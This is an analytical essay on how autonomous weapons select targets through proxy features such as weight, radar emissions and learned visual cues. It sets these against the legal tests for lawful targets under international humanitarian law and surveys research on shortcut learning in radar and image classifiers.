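# Moral reasons and proxy features in machine target selection

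## What a weapon detects and what makes a target lawful

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Whoever activates it chooses roughly where and for how long it will operate, but a sensor and a rule for reading the sensor determine who or what it hits. The anti-personnel mine is an old and very crude example. *Target profiles*, a 2019 paper by Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons policy, describes a common design in which a weight of more than 10 kg on a spring sets off the mine. Armies lay these mines against enemy soldiers, but farmers, most schoolchildren and many goats also weigh more than 10 kg.

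Weight is a proxy feature here, meaning a measurable feature that stands in for whatever makes someone a legitimate target but is distinct from it. More recent weapons measure heat, shape, movement, sound or radar emissions, and some pass the readings to a target classifier, a program that determines whether sensor data match a target category. These features are better proxies than weight, but they are still distinct from the facts that permit an attack in war, such as that a person is fighting for the enemy and has not surrendered, or that an object serves the enemy's military action.

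Definitions differ on whether a mine is an autonomous weapon. Britain's Ministry of Defence for some years reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", and on that basis declared that it had no fully autonomous weapons. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) contrast demanding definitions like this with a standard view, which the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) share. Landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home in on radar transmitters all qualify under the standard view. A UN expert group has since agreed a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons that largely follows the American one. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September (United Nations 2026).

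Lundgren and Wood find the standard definition too broad for most regulatory work. That breadth is useful for discussing proxies, because a mine has the proxy problem even though it contains no software. The definition excludes decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for humans but do not themselves apply force.

### Sensor, analysis, force

Article 36 describes how these weapons work in three steps. A sensor produces data about the surroundings. An analysis compares the data with a set of conditions. If the conditions hold, the weapon applies force then and there, without a human looking at the data first. In the mine, the pressure plate is the sensor, the spring's resistance serves as the analysis, and the explosive supplies the force. Some models have a tripwire instead of a pressure plate, and the condition is a certain pull on the fuse.

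With an artillery shell, by contrast, the gunner judges that the target is at a certain place at a certain time, and the shell goes there. Nothing in the shell describes the target. Article 36 calls this applying force to a "where and when". A mine applies force to a "what", so it needs a description of its target. This description is its target profile, the set of sensor conditions under which the weapon applies force. The conditions usually pick out a signature, a measurable pattern used to identify something. Some anti-armour munitions respond to the heat shape of a vehicle, some torpedoes to the sound of a ship, and some missile defences to a radar signature.

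The things that match a weapon's profile are not always the things its designers meant it to attack. The mismatch is large for anti-personnel mines. An anti-vehicle mine that needs 150 kg to go off has a narrower profile because far fewer things weigh that much, though a tractor does. In diplomatic talks on anti-vehicle mines, the complaint about "sensitive fuzes" was that they bring the mine's profile too close to that of an anti-personnel mine. By contrast, a weapon that stores the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships would match very little besides those ships.

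A weapon with a very exact profile will miss real targets whose readings are slightly off, while a crude profile includes things that nobody meant to attack. Anything that matches the profile triggers the weapon, whether or not it is an intended target. Some mismatch between the profile and the intended targets is there from the start, because engineers choose characteristics that a sensor can detect to represent a type of target. Article 36 calls a profile "always only an approximation of intent" and adds that the mismatch becomes more likely to matter the longer the weapon stays active and the more varied the objects it meets.

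A commander therefore needs to know more than the intended target. Suppose a weapon responds to the heat of vehicle engines, and a commander sends it against enemy armour in a district where civilians also drive. Article 36 thinks the commander could not use ignorance that civilian cars fit the profile as a defence, and it is hard to disagree. The paper also points out that if the weapon strikes only once, its chance of hitting a military vehicle depends on how many civilian vehicles are nearby.

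### What makes a target lawful

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, sets conditions on what a weapon may hit, whatever its designers intended. Much of this law is in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Target status is the legal and moral property that makes a person or object liable to attack. The ICRC's casebook lists who and what may have this status: combatants, fighters, civilians who directly participate in hostilities, and military objectives.

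Combatants are, roughly, the members of a party's armed forces apart from medical and religious personnel, and their counterparts in armed groups are called "fighters". Civilians are immune from attack except while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. Combatants regain immunity when wounds, sickness or surrender put them out of the fight (*hors de combat*). The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) observes that a person can change from a lawful target to a protected person within seconds.

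For objects, Article 52(2) of the Protocol has a test in two parts, and an object must pass both:

1. By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying it, capturing it or putting it out of action, wholly or in part, would bring a definite military advantage as things stand at that moment.

Any object that is not a military objective is a civilian object. A hotel can be a military objective by use while it houses troops, but it becomes a civilian object again when they leave. A bridge that enemy forces are about to cross can be a military objective by purpose.

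When attackers are in doubt, the Protocol also requires them to presume that a person is a civilian (Article 50(1)) and that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not in military use (Article 52(3)).

The facts that decide whether a target is lawful are not physical quantities. Combatant status is the closest to being visible, because soldiers wear uniforms, but a uniform is evidence of membership in an armed force, and membership is a relation between a person and an organisation. Direct participation in hostilities depends on purpose. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected if he wants them for personal gain, but is a lawful target during the theft if he wants them for the enemy. Surrender is an act of communication with no agreed form. France and Belgium interpret a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States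 interpret it as a wish to talk. The status of an object depends partly on the enemy's plans and partly on the attacker's, neither of which is a feature of the object.

Let r(x) be everything that the weapon's sensors record about x, and let s(x) be the target status of x. If r(x) = r(y) while s(x) ≠ s(y), no rule that uses only r can classify both x and y correctly. Better computing does not help, because the rule receives the same input in both cases. The ICRC's cases are of this kind, or close to it. A soldier who lays down a weapon and raises his hands may produce much the same readings as one who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. A utility truck full of enemy soldiers has the same shape as one full of fleeing civilians.

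Only a richer r, drawn from another sensor, a longer look or information from elsewhere, could separate them. Sometimes that would be enough. Someone who followed the thief for a day would see him go to a market or an enemy camp, although by then the theft would be long over. The ICRC holds that these judgements cannot be reduced at all to formulae or numerical values that a programmer could put into a target profile. The examples do not support a claim that strong. They show that particular readings leave status open, but a much longer list of cues might still identify it tolerably well.

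A rifleman also has to infer target status from what he sees and hears, including uniforms. But he judges a particular person while looking at them, and he can take into account an odd detail that nobody listed beforehand. The user of an autonomous weapon has to make the legal judgement on activating it, before anyone knows which person or object it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC rests much of its case on this difference in timing, and its argument here seems sound whatever one thinks of the claim about formulae.

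A target's signature best matches its legal status when the target is what lawyers call a military objective by nature, such as a warship, tank or military radar. The contribution these objects make to military action varies little from day to day, and they tend not to resemble civilian objects. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon whose profile describes the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of enemy submarine. But military objectives by nature must still meet the second part of the Article 52(2) test. A tank that burned out an hour ago is still warm and tank-shaped, but hitting it again may offer no military advantage.

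The presumption of civilian status fits a target profile least well, because it depends on a person's doubt about a target, while a weapon detects only whether there is a match. A designer could set strict conditions for a match, or add exceptions so that the weapon holds fire when it detects, for instance, a medical emblem. Article 36 objects that such exceptions reverse the presumption, because people and things would be protected only if the weapon recognised them as protected, whereas the law protects them unless there is evidence against them.

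### How often a match is right

A match is only a sign of target status, so it matters how often matches are correct. Four quantities describe this. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true targets that the classifier marks as targets. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-targets that it marks as targets. The base rate, b, is the share of true targets among everything the classifier examines. Precision is the share of items it marks as targets that are true targets.

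The first three fix the fourth. Out of N items, bN are true targets, and the classifier marks TPR × bN of them. The other (1 − b)N items are not targets, and it marks FPR × (1 − b)N of those. Divide the correct marks by all the marks, and N cancels:

precision = TPR × b / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

A hypothetical classifier marks 95% of military vehicles and wrongly marks 2% of civilian ones. It examines 10,000 vehicles in three different places.

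| Base rate | Military vehicles marked | Civilian vehicles marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 97.9% |
| 10% | 950 | 180 | 84.1% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32.4% |

The classifier is the same in every row. On a front line where half the traffic is military, nearly all the vehicles it identifies as military are military. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is military, about two-thirds of those it identifies are not. A commander therefore cannot work out from the manufacturer's 95% and 2% figures alone how many of the weapon's targets will be lawful.

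A mine responds to every soldier and every civilian who steps on it and is heavy enough to set it off, so in the formula its TPR and FPR are both 1. Its precision is then b / (b + 1 − b) = b, the share of soldiers among those people. The spring does not distinguish soldiers from civilians, so any discrimination comes from the choice of where to lay the mine and whom to keep out.

The same arithmetic helps explain how armed forces use more advanced systems. The ICRC reports that they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. That pushes b towards 1, and when b is 1 the false positive rate no longer matters. But b must count only lawful targets, and there may be wounded soldiers inside the barriers who are not lawful targets. If 100 enemy soldiers are inside and 20 of them are incapacitated or have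 surrendered, a weapon that detects soldiers without distinguishing those 20 has a precision of 80%, even with no civilians present. Precision falls as more soldiers are incapacitated or surrender during the fighting.

Precision is also an average, but the law applies to each strike. In the ICRC's view, a commander must be satisfied before activating a weapon that every possible strike will be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it. Neither Article 50 nor Article 52 sets a percentage above which a target's status is no longer in doubt.

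### Reasons and correlates

Error rates measure how often a weapon hits the right things, but not whether it hits them for the right reason. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions that a system must meet if humans are to have meaningful control over it. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of humans and the relevant facts around it. A morally relevant reason is a fact that counts for or against an attack, such as that a person is fighting or has surrendered. Following Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, they describe tracking by what the system would do if the facts were different. For example, if children were present, it would register them and change its behaviour accordingly. The tracing condition requires that an outcome lead back to at least one human who understands,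 or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for it. The paper illustrates a failure of tracking with a naval defence system that treats an incoming missile as friendly because allies usually have missiles of that kind. The system responds to the missile's make, although the commanders' reason concerned whose missile it was.

Suppose an officer lays a mine on a path that only enemy soldiers use, and every soldier who steps on it is a lawful target at the time. Its precision is 1. Yet it would also have gone off if one of them had thrown away his rifle and come forward with his hands up. One can reply that the officer laid the mine because he knew who used the path, and that the officer and the mine together make up the system. Philosophers disagree about how much of the responsiveness to reasons has to lie in the device.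 A radar signature or a trained classifier's output correlates with target status far better than weight does, but it raises the same question of whether a weapon that responds to a correlate of target status responds to the reason for attacking.

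## How a legal category becomes a sensor signature

A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has a reason for the attack, but the weapon works from a target profile. The steps from reason to engagement run through the target's legal status, a target category, a set of features, a match score and a threshold. People make the decisions at most of these steps, and each step leaves out something that mattered at the one before.

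Suppose a commander must send transport aircraft through a valley tomorrow night. An enemy missile battery somewhere in the valley uses a radar to find aircraft, and its crew could shoot the transports down.

### From the reason to the strike

The commander wants to destroy the radar because it would guide missiles at these aircraft on this night. If headquarters cancels the flight, that reason no longer applies, though there may still be other grounds for attacking the radar.

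The commander and legal advisers next determine the radar's legal status by applying the two-part test of Article 52(2). Their yes-or-no answer does not record how much the attack matters or that the advantage depended on the flight. It may also apply more to a description of the radar than to the radar itself. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that NATO staff validate a target as it appears in an intelligence folder, sometimes weeks before anyone attacks it.

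The staff do not know where the radar is, so they cannot send an ordinary missile to that spot. Instead, they give the weapon a category to search for, such as "active hostile air-defence radars". The commander picks the category within political limits. In NATO, the council of member states decides which sets of targets the staff may work on. The commander's judgement now applies to every radar of that description, including ones that nobody has examined. Sari gives the example of mobile rocket launchers, which are military objectives as a class, but this does not establish whether a particular object detected by the sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

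Engineers and intelligence analysts then need features that a sensor can measure. *Combat Code Compliance* (Afina 2024), a doctoral thesis on the law of AI targeting, calls these features descriptors. They are numbers that represent properties of a whole image or one part of it, such as the windows of a building. Programmers can choose the descriptors, or a learning algorithm can derive them from examples. Afina imagines a program that finds hidden military bases in satellite images by using features that no human picked and perhaps no human could explain.

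This step leaves out whatever the sensor cannot measure. When the features are learned, the people in charge may also no longer know what the profile contains. Article 36 warns that the things that trigger a false match may look nothing like the target to a human, which makes them hard for a commander to foresee.

Once the weapon is operating, it compares its readings with the profile and computes a score for how well they fit, without anyone making a decision. The score doesn't show why the fit was good or bad, so a blurred view of a tank and a sharp view of a tractor might both score 0.7. The score is also not the probability that the target is lawful, because that also depends on how common lawful targets are where the weapon is searching.

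Someone has to set the threshold score above which the weapon strikes. Sari counts this among the decisions that people make before launch, but the law does not give them a number. He reports that Norway's military manual permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Even the Norwegian standard does not translate into a threshold of 0.5 unless the developers have calibrated the scores as probabilities for the area where the weapon will be used.

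Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, argues that using AI requires armed forces to turn open-ended legal rules into technical parameters, and that this will probably make the law itself more definite. But a number that an engineer chose during testing could also become the working standard without anyone having defended it as an interpretation of the law.

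A fixed threshold also doesn't adjust to the stakes. In Sari's view, the certainty an attacker needs should vary with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. A weapon with a fixed threshold requires the same certainty to attack a radar on an empty hillside as to attack a radar next to a school.

If headquarters cancels the flight while the weapon is in the air, that doesn't change whether the weapon strikes unless someone can still call it off. Orders to soldiers lose information too. A soldier told to destroy the radars in the valley has also been given a category, but he may recover some of what the order left out when he arrives and sees whose radars they are.

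### What ties a feature to a status

How much this loss matters depends on why the feature goes with the status in the first place.

Some features are part of the military function itself. An air-defence radar finds aircraft by sending out radio waves and detecting the echoes. Moving the radar doesn't remove this signal, and switching it off stops it from finding aircraft. Such a feature is a less reliable sign of a military target where civilians perform a similar function. Airports also use radar to find aircraft, so the weapon needs details of the signal that distinguish an air-defence radar from an airport's.

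Other features are signs that people have agreed on, such as uniforms and the red cross. These are reliable as long as people keep to the convention, but many members of armed groups wear no uniform. A soldier who surrenders is still wearing his, and it looks the same as before. His surrender is a defeater, a fact that cancels the support a sign gives.

A tank's shape is a physical trait of a type of equipment. Designers gave the tank its armour and gun for fighting, so its shape is linked to military action in most places. But a tank keeps that shape when it is no longer used for fighting, such as after it has burned out or been put on a plinth outside a museum.

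The weakest proxies are correlates such as the road a vehicle is on, the time of day, or the surrounding buildings. They correlate with target status only because of how a particular enemy and the local civilians happen to behave. Suppose 10% of the lorries in a district are military, and during a night curfew 90% of the military lorries and 2% of the civilian ones are on the road. A weapon that treated night driving as the sign of a military lorry would have a precision of 83%. If the authorities then lift the curfew and 30% of civilian lorries drive at night, precision falls to 25%, although the lorries and the base rate have not changed. A radar's emission and a tank's shape are stronger proxies because lifting a curfew does not change them.

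This is also why objects that are military by nature are easier to encode than objects that are military by use. A missile launcher contributes to military action because of the function it was built for, and that function largely determines its shape and signals. A lawyer can assess missile launchers once as a class, and an engineer can then look for features they share.

A hotel building looks the same after troops move in. "Hotels" is not a category of military objectives, and whether a building belongs to the category "hotels with troops in them" depends on who is staying there. A designer would have to rely on signs of the troops, such as lorries outside and people coming and going at odd hours, but an aid agency might produce the same signs. Someone would also have to repeat the legal judgement for each hotel, and again whenever its occupants changed.

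### The Harpy and the SPICE-250

Sari compares two ways of dividing the work between people and weapon. He models them on real products but treats them as ideal types.

The Harpy, from Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Its users program the area before launch, but they do not need to know where any radar is. The Harpy searches the area for radar emissions and compares each one with a stored library of known hostile air-defence systems. When it finds a match, it dives onto the transmitter, but it breaks off the attack if the radar stops emitting.

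The SPICE-250 is a guided munition with a camera-like sensor, made by another Israeli company, Rafael. According to Rafael, it uses deep learning before the strike to learn the characteristics of a type of target, then looks for them as it approaches. In standard use, the pilot still assigns a particular target to each weapon. Sari imagines a similar weapon that searches an area for more than one type of target and chooses among those it finds. In 2019 Rafael described automatic selection of a secondary target only as a possible later addition, so Sari's version is partly hypothetical.

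| Task | Harpy configuration | SPICE-250 configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the category and the required certainty | People, before launch | People, before launch, for several categories |
| Recognise a member of the category | Weapon, by radar emission | Weapon, by learned visual features |
| Choose among several members | Not part of the weapon's task | Weapon, by criteria that people set |
| Keep hold of the target until the strike | Little need, as it strikes on confirmation | Weapon, by tracking |

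Sari argues that the Harpy confirms its target by the feature that defines the category, the hostile emission. On his account, recognising a particular radar therefore directly applies the legal judgement that people made before launch, and it needs no separate judgement about what the object is. The SPICE-250 configuration uses learned features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, so its reliability depends on how good those proxies are.

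The category was "active hostile air-defence radar", and the emission is good evidence that a radar is active. It is better evidence than a photograph of the antenna, because a wrecked radar does not emit. It is also fairly good evidence that the source is an air-defence radar, provided that the library is accurate and the signal is distinctive.

A library of signal types is a poor guide to whether a radar is hostile. It can list the models that the enemy uses, but an ally, a neutral neighbour or the attacker's own army may have bought the same model. The sensor would then record much the same signal from a lawful target and an unlawful one. The weapon would treat a radar as hostile because of its make, just as the naval system in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example treated a missile as friendly because of its make. A library of individual transmitters would reduce these errors, but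 only for transmitters that analysts had already recorded.

Whether a match is hostile depends mostly on the choice of area. If the users are right that only the enemy operates such radars there, then every match is an enemy radar. That may be a good basis for an attack, but it relies on what the users knew about the area at launch, which can go out of date. Sari cites a search time of two and a half hours for the Harpy, and in that time friendly forces might capture a radar and switch it back on.

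The emission also does not show what is next to the radar, and it would be the same if the crew had parked beside a clinic. Sari says that nobody can assess the expected harm to civilians without knowing the target's immediate surroundings. One of his proposals is to program weapons to break off an attack when they detect a risk to civilians. A weapon whose only sensor is a radar receiver could not do that, because a clinic does not emit radar signals.

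Sari is right that the Harpy's feature is closer to target status than most visual features are, but it is still a proxy. His term "hostile emission" combines a measurement with an assumption about who is in the area. The SPICE-250 configuration might do better on some questions, since a camera could in principle register the clinic or a friendly marking on a vehicle. Whether the weapon would use this information depends on what it has learned.

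Sari also worries that if a weapon learns by adjusting its own features or thresholds, it is no longer clearly applying the category people gave it and may be starting to change that category. Rafael's statement, however, refers to learning before the strike. If the learning stops by then, people can at least test the finished profile before they use it.

### Afina's defence of proxies

Sari cites Afina's thesis on the difficulty of matching against proxy features, but her discussion mostly defends their use. She defines proxy data as data that indicate the information sought without directly containing it. Human Rights Watch had argued that fully autonomous weapons could not identify combatants who have no physical markings. Afina replies that combatants can be identified in other ways, and that markings do not prove that someone is a lawful target, because a soldier in uniform may be out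 of the fight. With secretive armed groups, indirect signs may be the only evidence available. She concludes that using proxies is not unlawful in itself, and that the test is whether the system's results comply with the law.

Afina goes further and suggests that attackers may sometimes have a duty to use proxies as a precaution. Her example is a hospital where someone has put a sticker next to the red cross, so that image recognition fails to register the emblem. A system that also took account of vehicles rushing in and out might still identify the building as a hospital. She concedes that heavy traffic could equally indicate a busy military post, and proposes collecting more data, of more kinds, to address this.

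Afina's own main case suggests that this answer has limits. In February 1991 the United States bombed the Al-Amiriyyah air-raid shelter in Baghdad, believing it was a military command centre. American officials cited fences and barbed wire, intercepted military communications, and aerial and satellite images of military vehicles and personnel. But a sign at the entrance identified the building as a numbered public shelter, and journalists who visited after the bombing reported no trace of a command centre. Afina thinks the attackers should not have relied on aerial surveillance alone and should have sought information from the ground. She adds that a nursery school, a supermarket and a mosque were close by, which were also proxies and suggested civilian use.

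The attackers already had several kinds of proxy. Adding more helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. A guarded public shelter is about as likely as a headquarters to have a fence and barbed wire, so someone who has noticed the fence learns little from the wire. Evidence more closely tied to how the building was used, such as who went in at night, would have been better.

The legal definition of civilians creates a different difficulty, because the law defines combatants and military objectives by positive criteria, and civilians and civilian objects as everyone and everything else. Afina infers that automatic target recognition should look only for lawful targets and treat whatever it does not recognise as protected. She would require very high confidence for a match and accept that the weapon will then miss more lawful targets. This rule is sensible as far as it goes,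 and it fits the presumption of civilian status better than a list of protected things would.

Afina also says that developers could then concentrate their testing on the features of targets, since they would be assuming that everything else is protected, but they would still need to test on non-targets. The assumption protects a tractor only if the classifier does not match it as a tank. To find out how often such false matches happen, developers have to test the classifier on things that are not tanks, which share no common signature and cannot all be listed. Any measured false positive rate therefore covers only the kinds of non-targets included in the test. Similarly, Article 36 says that someone who has tested a heat profile only on armoured vehicles should not tell a commander that the weapon will attack only armoured vehicles.

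When a weapon selects people, looking only for lawful targets is not enough even in principle. A surrendering soldier still meets the positive description of a combatant, and his surrender is the defeater that protects him. Afina recognises this elsewhere in the thesis, saying that developers must train such systems on local words and gestures of surrender as well as on raised hands and white flags. But a weapon trained this way is also looking for signs of protection, and it still counts a soldier as a match if his gesture was not in the training data.

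## Why trained classifiers rely on correlated features

When a weapon recognises targets by learned features, as in Sari's SPICE-250 configuration, developers collect images, people label them, and an algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels. Nobody has to write down what a tank looks like. The classifier can use anything in the images that helps predict the labels, including features unrelated to tanks.

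### What training optimises

This method is supervised training. Each example pairs an input xᵢ, such as an image, with a label yᵢ. The classifier f gives a probability to each possible label, and a loss function ℓ is small when the correct label gets a high probability. Training looks for the settings θ that make the average loss over all n examples as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

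The loss formula has terms for inputs, labels and outputs, but none for which feature ought to matter. Two classifiers with the same outputs on the training images have the same loss, even if one responds to gun barrels and the other to the mud on a firing range.

The label is itself a proxy, because an annotator who writes "tank" is judging a picture that may not show whether the tank still works or whose it is. Annotators also make mistakes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute some of the weaker results in *ATRNet-STAR* to noisy labels, even though 14 labellers and two inspectors spent about four months annotating the radar images. Some mistakes are worse than noise because they link the label to the background. If an annotator can't make out a blurred vehicle and calls it a tank because it is on a firing range, the label depends partly on the background, and checking the classifier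 against such labels would not reveal the problem.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 images, half of tanks and half of tractors. Most of the tanks are on a firing range and most of the tractors are on farmland, so the background matches the label in 98% of the images. The vehicle's shape matches the label in only 90%, because some vehicles are blurred or half hidden. A classifier that relies on the background makes 20 errors and one that relies on shape makes 100, so training favours the background.

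Even the best combination of the two cues follows the background whenever they conflict, if the cues are independent given the label, meaning that a misleading background is no more likely when the shape is unclear. The weight of evidence from a cue that is right with probability p is its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is 3.9 for the background and 2.2 for shape. The best combination adds these weights when the cues agree and subtracts the smaller from the larger when they conflict, so shape can never outweigh the background. The cues conflict in 116 of the 1,000 images, and the background is right in 98 of those. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves that logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, gives independent cues exactly these weights if it has enough data.

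If the fighting moves to an area where tanks and tractors turn up equally often on both kinds of ground, the background will match the label only half the time.

| Cues used | Errors in training | Average loss in training | Errors per 1,000 after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 100 | 0.325 | 100 |
| Background only | 20 | 0.098 | 500 |
| Both | 20 | 0.064 | 500 |

A classifier that uses both shape and background has a lower loss than one that uses only background, because it is more confident when the cues agree and less confident when they conflict. But it gives the same answer in every case. After the move, it misclassifies 250 tractors as tanks.

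A cautious strike threshold would help somewhat. When the cues conflict, the classifier assigns a probability of 0.84 to the class the background indicates, so a weapon with a threshold of 0.9 would hold fire. But that threshold would also have kept it from firing at 59 of the 500 tanks in the training images. And if the background had matched the label in 99.9% of those images, the probability in a conflict would be 0.99 and the weapon would strike. The scores also become outdated without warning. After the move, the background is right in only 10% of conflicts, but the classifier still assigns a probability of 0.84 to the class it indicates.

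In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues popularised the term "shortcut learning" for a trained model's reliance on a feature that predicts the label in its data but fails elsewhere. The same year, D'Amour and colleagues described a related problem, underspecification, in which several solutions score equally well on the training data but behave differently later. If the background and the shape both agreed with the label in all 1,000 images, nothing in the data would favour one over the other. In Alavi's linear model, ordinary training then gives more weight to whichever cue has the larger numerical values in the input. A conspicuous background could therefore outweigh a faint shape, even if the shape always matched the label. Clearer pictures of tanks on the same range would not necessarily help.

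### Ground clutter in radar images

Evidence that this happens with military vehicles comes mostly from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which makes images of the ground from radar echoes in any weather, day or night. The standard test of vehicle recognition is MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released in the 1990s. Researchers train networks on images from a radar looking down at 17 degrees and test them on images taken at 15 degrees. The best networks score about 99%. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the studies in this field use MSTAR.

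The vehicles stood on flat grassland. Clutter, the radar echoes from the ground around a vehicle, varies in strength and texture with the height, density and wetness of the grass. The grass has no bearing on a vehicle's type, but in MSTAR each type tends to appear with its own clutter, which is much the same in the training and test images.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much this matters to eight networks. They divided each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the clutter, and used a method from game theory, the Shapley value, to split the network's score for the correct type among the three. Let v(S) be the score when only the regions in S are intact and faint random noise replaces the rest. With c for clutter, t for the target vehicle and s for shadow, the clutter's contribution is

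φ(c) = ⅓[v(c) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(c,t) − v(t)] + ⅙[v(c,s) − v(s)] + ⅓[v(c,t,s) − v(t,s)]

Each bracket is the rise in the score when the clutter is restored, and the weights average these rises over every order in which the regions could be restored. A network that recognised only the vehicle and its shadow would have a φ(c) near zero.

The clutter's share of the total ranged from 27% to 50% across the eight networks and was larger than the vehicle's in four of them. The network with the highest test accuracy, ConvNeXt-Tiny at 98.2%, also had the largest clutter share, 50% against 27% for the vehicle. In A-ConvNet, a small network, the clutter's share rose early in training. For four of the ten types, the vehicle's contribution was negative, so replacing the vehicle with noise tended to raise the score for the right answer.

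To find the cause, Li and colleagues calculated the ratio of the vehicle's average brightness to the clutter's. The ratio differed between vehicle types but hardly at all between training and test images, so a network could partly identify a vehicle by its brightness relative to the grass around it. To test this, they rescaled the clutter so that the ratio varied at random within the same narrow range for every type. The clutter's share fell, which confirms that brightness was part of the explanation, but remained substantial in the networks with the most parameters, probably because rescaling leaves the texture of the grass intact.

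These shares depend on what replaces a missing region, and they divide up a score, so a 50% share does not mean the network would get half its answers wrong on different ground. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) summarises earlier experiments that measured accuracy directly. In one, Belloni and colleagues removed the clutter from images shown to a trained classifier, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Removing the vehicle instead reduced it to 27%. The blank areas, which the classifier had never seen in training, may have caused part of both falls.

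Shaya avoids this problem by training a separate network on each kind of masked image, so that the masks are the same in training and testing. To remove the vehicle from an MSTAR image, he blanks a central square of 96 by 96 pixels, which leaves a frame of grass 16 pixels wide. He runs the same comparison on ATRNet-STAR, which has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Liu and colleagues built this dataset partly to provide more varied scenes than MSTAR's single grass field. Each figure below is an average over three training runs of one type of network.

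| Test | Guessing | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 10% | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 2.5% | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 2.5% | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% |

A network trained only on the ground around the vehicles in MSTAR images identifies the correct vehicle nearly three-quarters of the time. Liu and colleagues included more scenes in their dataset, but networks could still use the ground as a shortcut. They report that time and cost kept them from moving the vehicles often, and they split the images randomly between training and testing. The same vehicle on the same patch of ground is therefore likely to appear in both sets, which may be why networks can identify it so well from the ground alone.

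The first two rows show that the background contains enough information to identify the vehicle, but a network trained on whole images might not use it. The last row is better evidence that it does. The networks in that row trained on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and Shaya tested them on factories, city streets and woodland. Hiding the background raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%, so the networks must have been using it, and it led them to misclassify vehicles.

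Most of the fall in accuracy remains when the network sees only the vehicle. On new images from the training scenes, the network scored 96.8% with whole images and 94.7% with the vehicle only. The "vehicle only" images still contain some clutter, because Shaya keeps an 80-by-80-pixel square and the median vehicle fits in a 45-by-45 box. But much of the loss probably comes from changes in how the vehicles themselves appear in new surroundings, which is a separate problem from the shortcut.

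### Do larger models still take shortcuts?

Many developers now start from a large model that has already trained on a broad collection of images. Such a model might rely less on the background because it has learned what vehicles look like in general. Shaya tested this with SARATR-X, which had trained on about 180,000 radar images by filling in parts that its developers had hidden. SARATR-X and his other network both scored 99.1% on the ordinary benchmark of whole MSTAR images, but with the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2% against 73.3%, and it also scored higher on ATRNet-STAR. Shaya takes this to mean that SARATR-X relies more on the background, but the result shows only that it can extract more from backgrounds when it has nothing else to use. He suggests, but did not test, that filling in hidden patches teaches a model a great deal about terrain.

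Models trained on ordinary photographs and their captions have the same weakness. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested two widely used models, CLIP and SigLIP 2, on Waterbirds, a standard set of pictures made by pasting land birds and water birds onto land and water backgrounds. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model classifies worst. Without further training, both models scored about 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They had evidently learned to associate birds with places from their original training data.

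Zaazou and Thomas then trained a simple classifier on top of each model, using pictures in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 62%, but it fell to 24% when the background matched in every training picture. That is well below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the classifier was mostly relying on the background. This is an example of underspecification, because the labels fitted the background as well as they fitted the bird.

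Chatbots that accept images make similar errors. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 cases in which a misleading feature causes a model to answer wrongly. In one, an umbrella on a sunny day makes the model answer that the weather is rainy. They tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about the original photographs. The best model scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

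Those scores exaggerate the problem, because the cases come from questions that one of the models, GPT-4o, had already got wrong. Yang and colleagues also kept a case only if at least one of three models did much worse on artificial images with the misleading feature than on images without it. The 124 cases came from 11,225 errors, so shortcuts may explain only a small share of such models' errors. But the first filter was GPT-4o's own diagnosis of its mistakes, which may have missed many that shortcuts caused.

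The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, but newer work finds the same pattern. *CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 models on counting the parts of familiar subjects. The models were 91.6% accurate when the image showed the usual number and 49.5% accurate when it had been altered to show a different one, while people stayed close to perfect. Most of the wrong answers were the usual number. Telling the models that the count might be unusual, or letting them reason before answering, made them rely more on the image. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports a comparable failure in robots, which sometimes ignored an instruction and carried out the task that had been paired with the scene in training.

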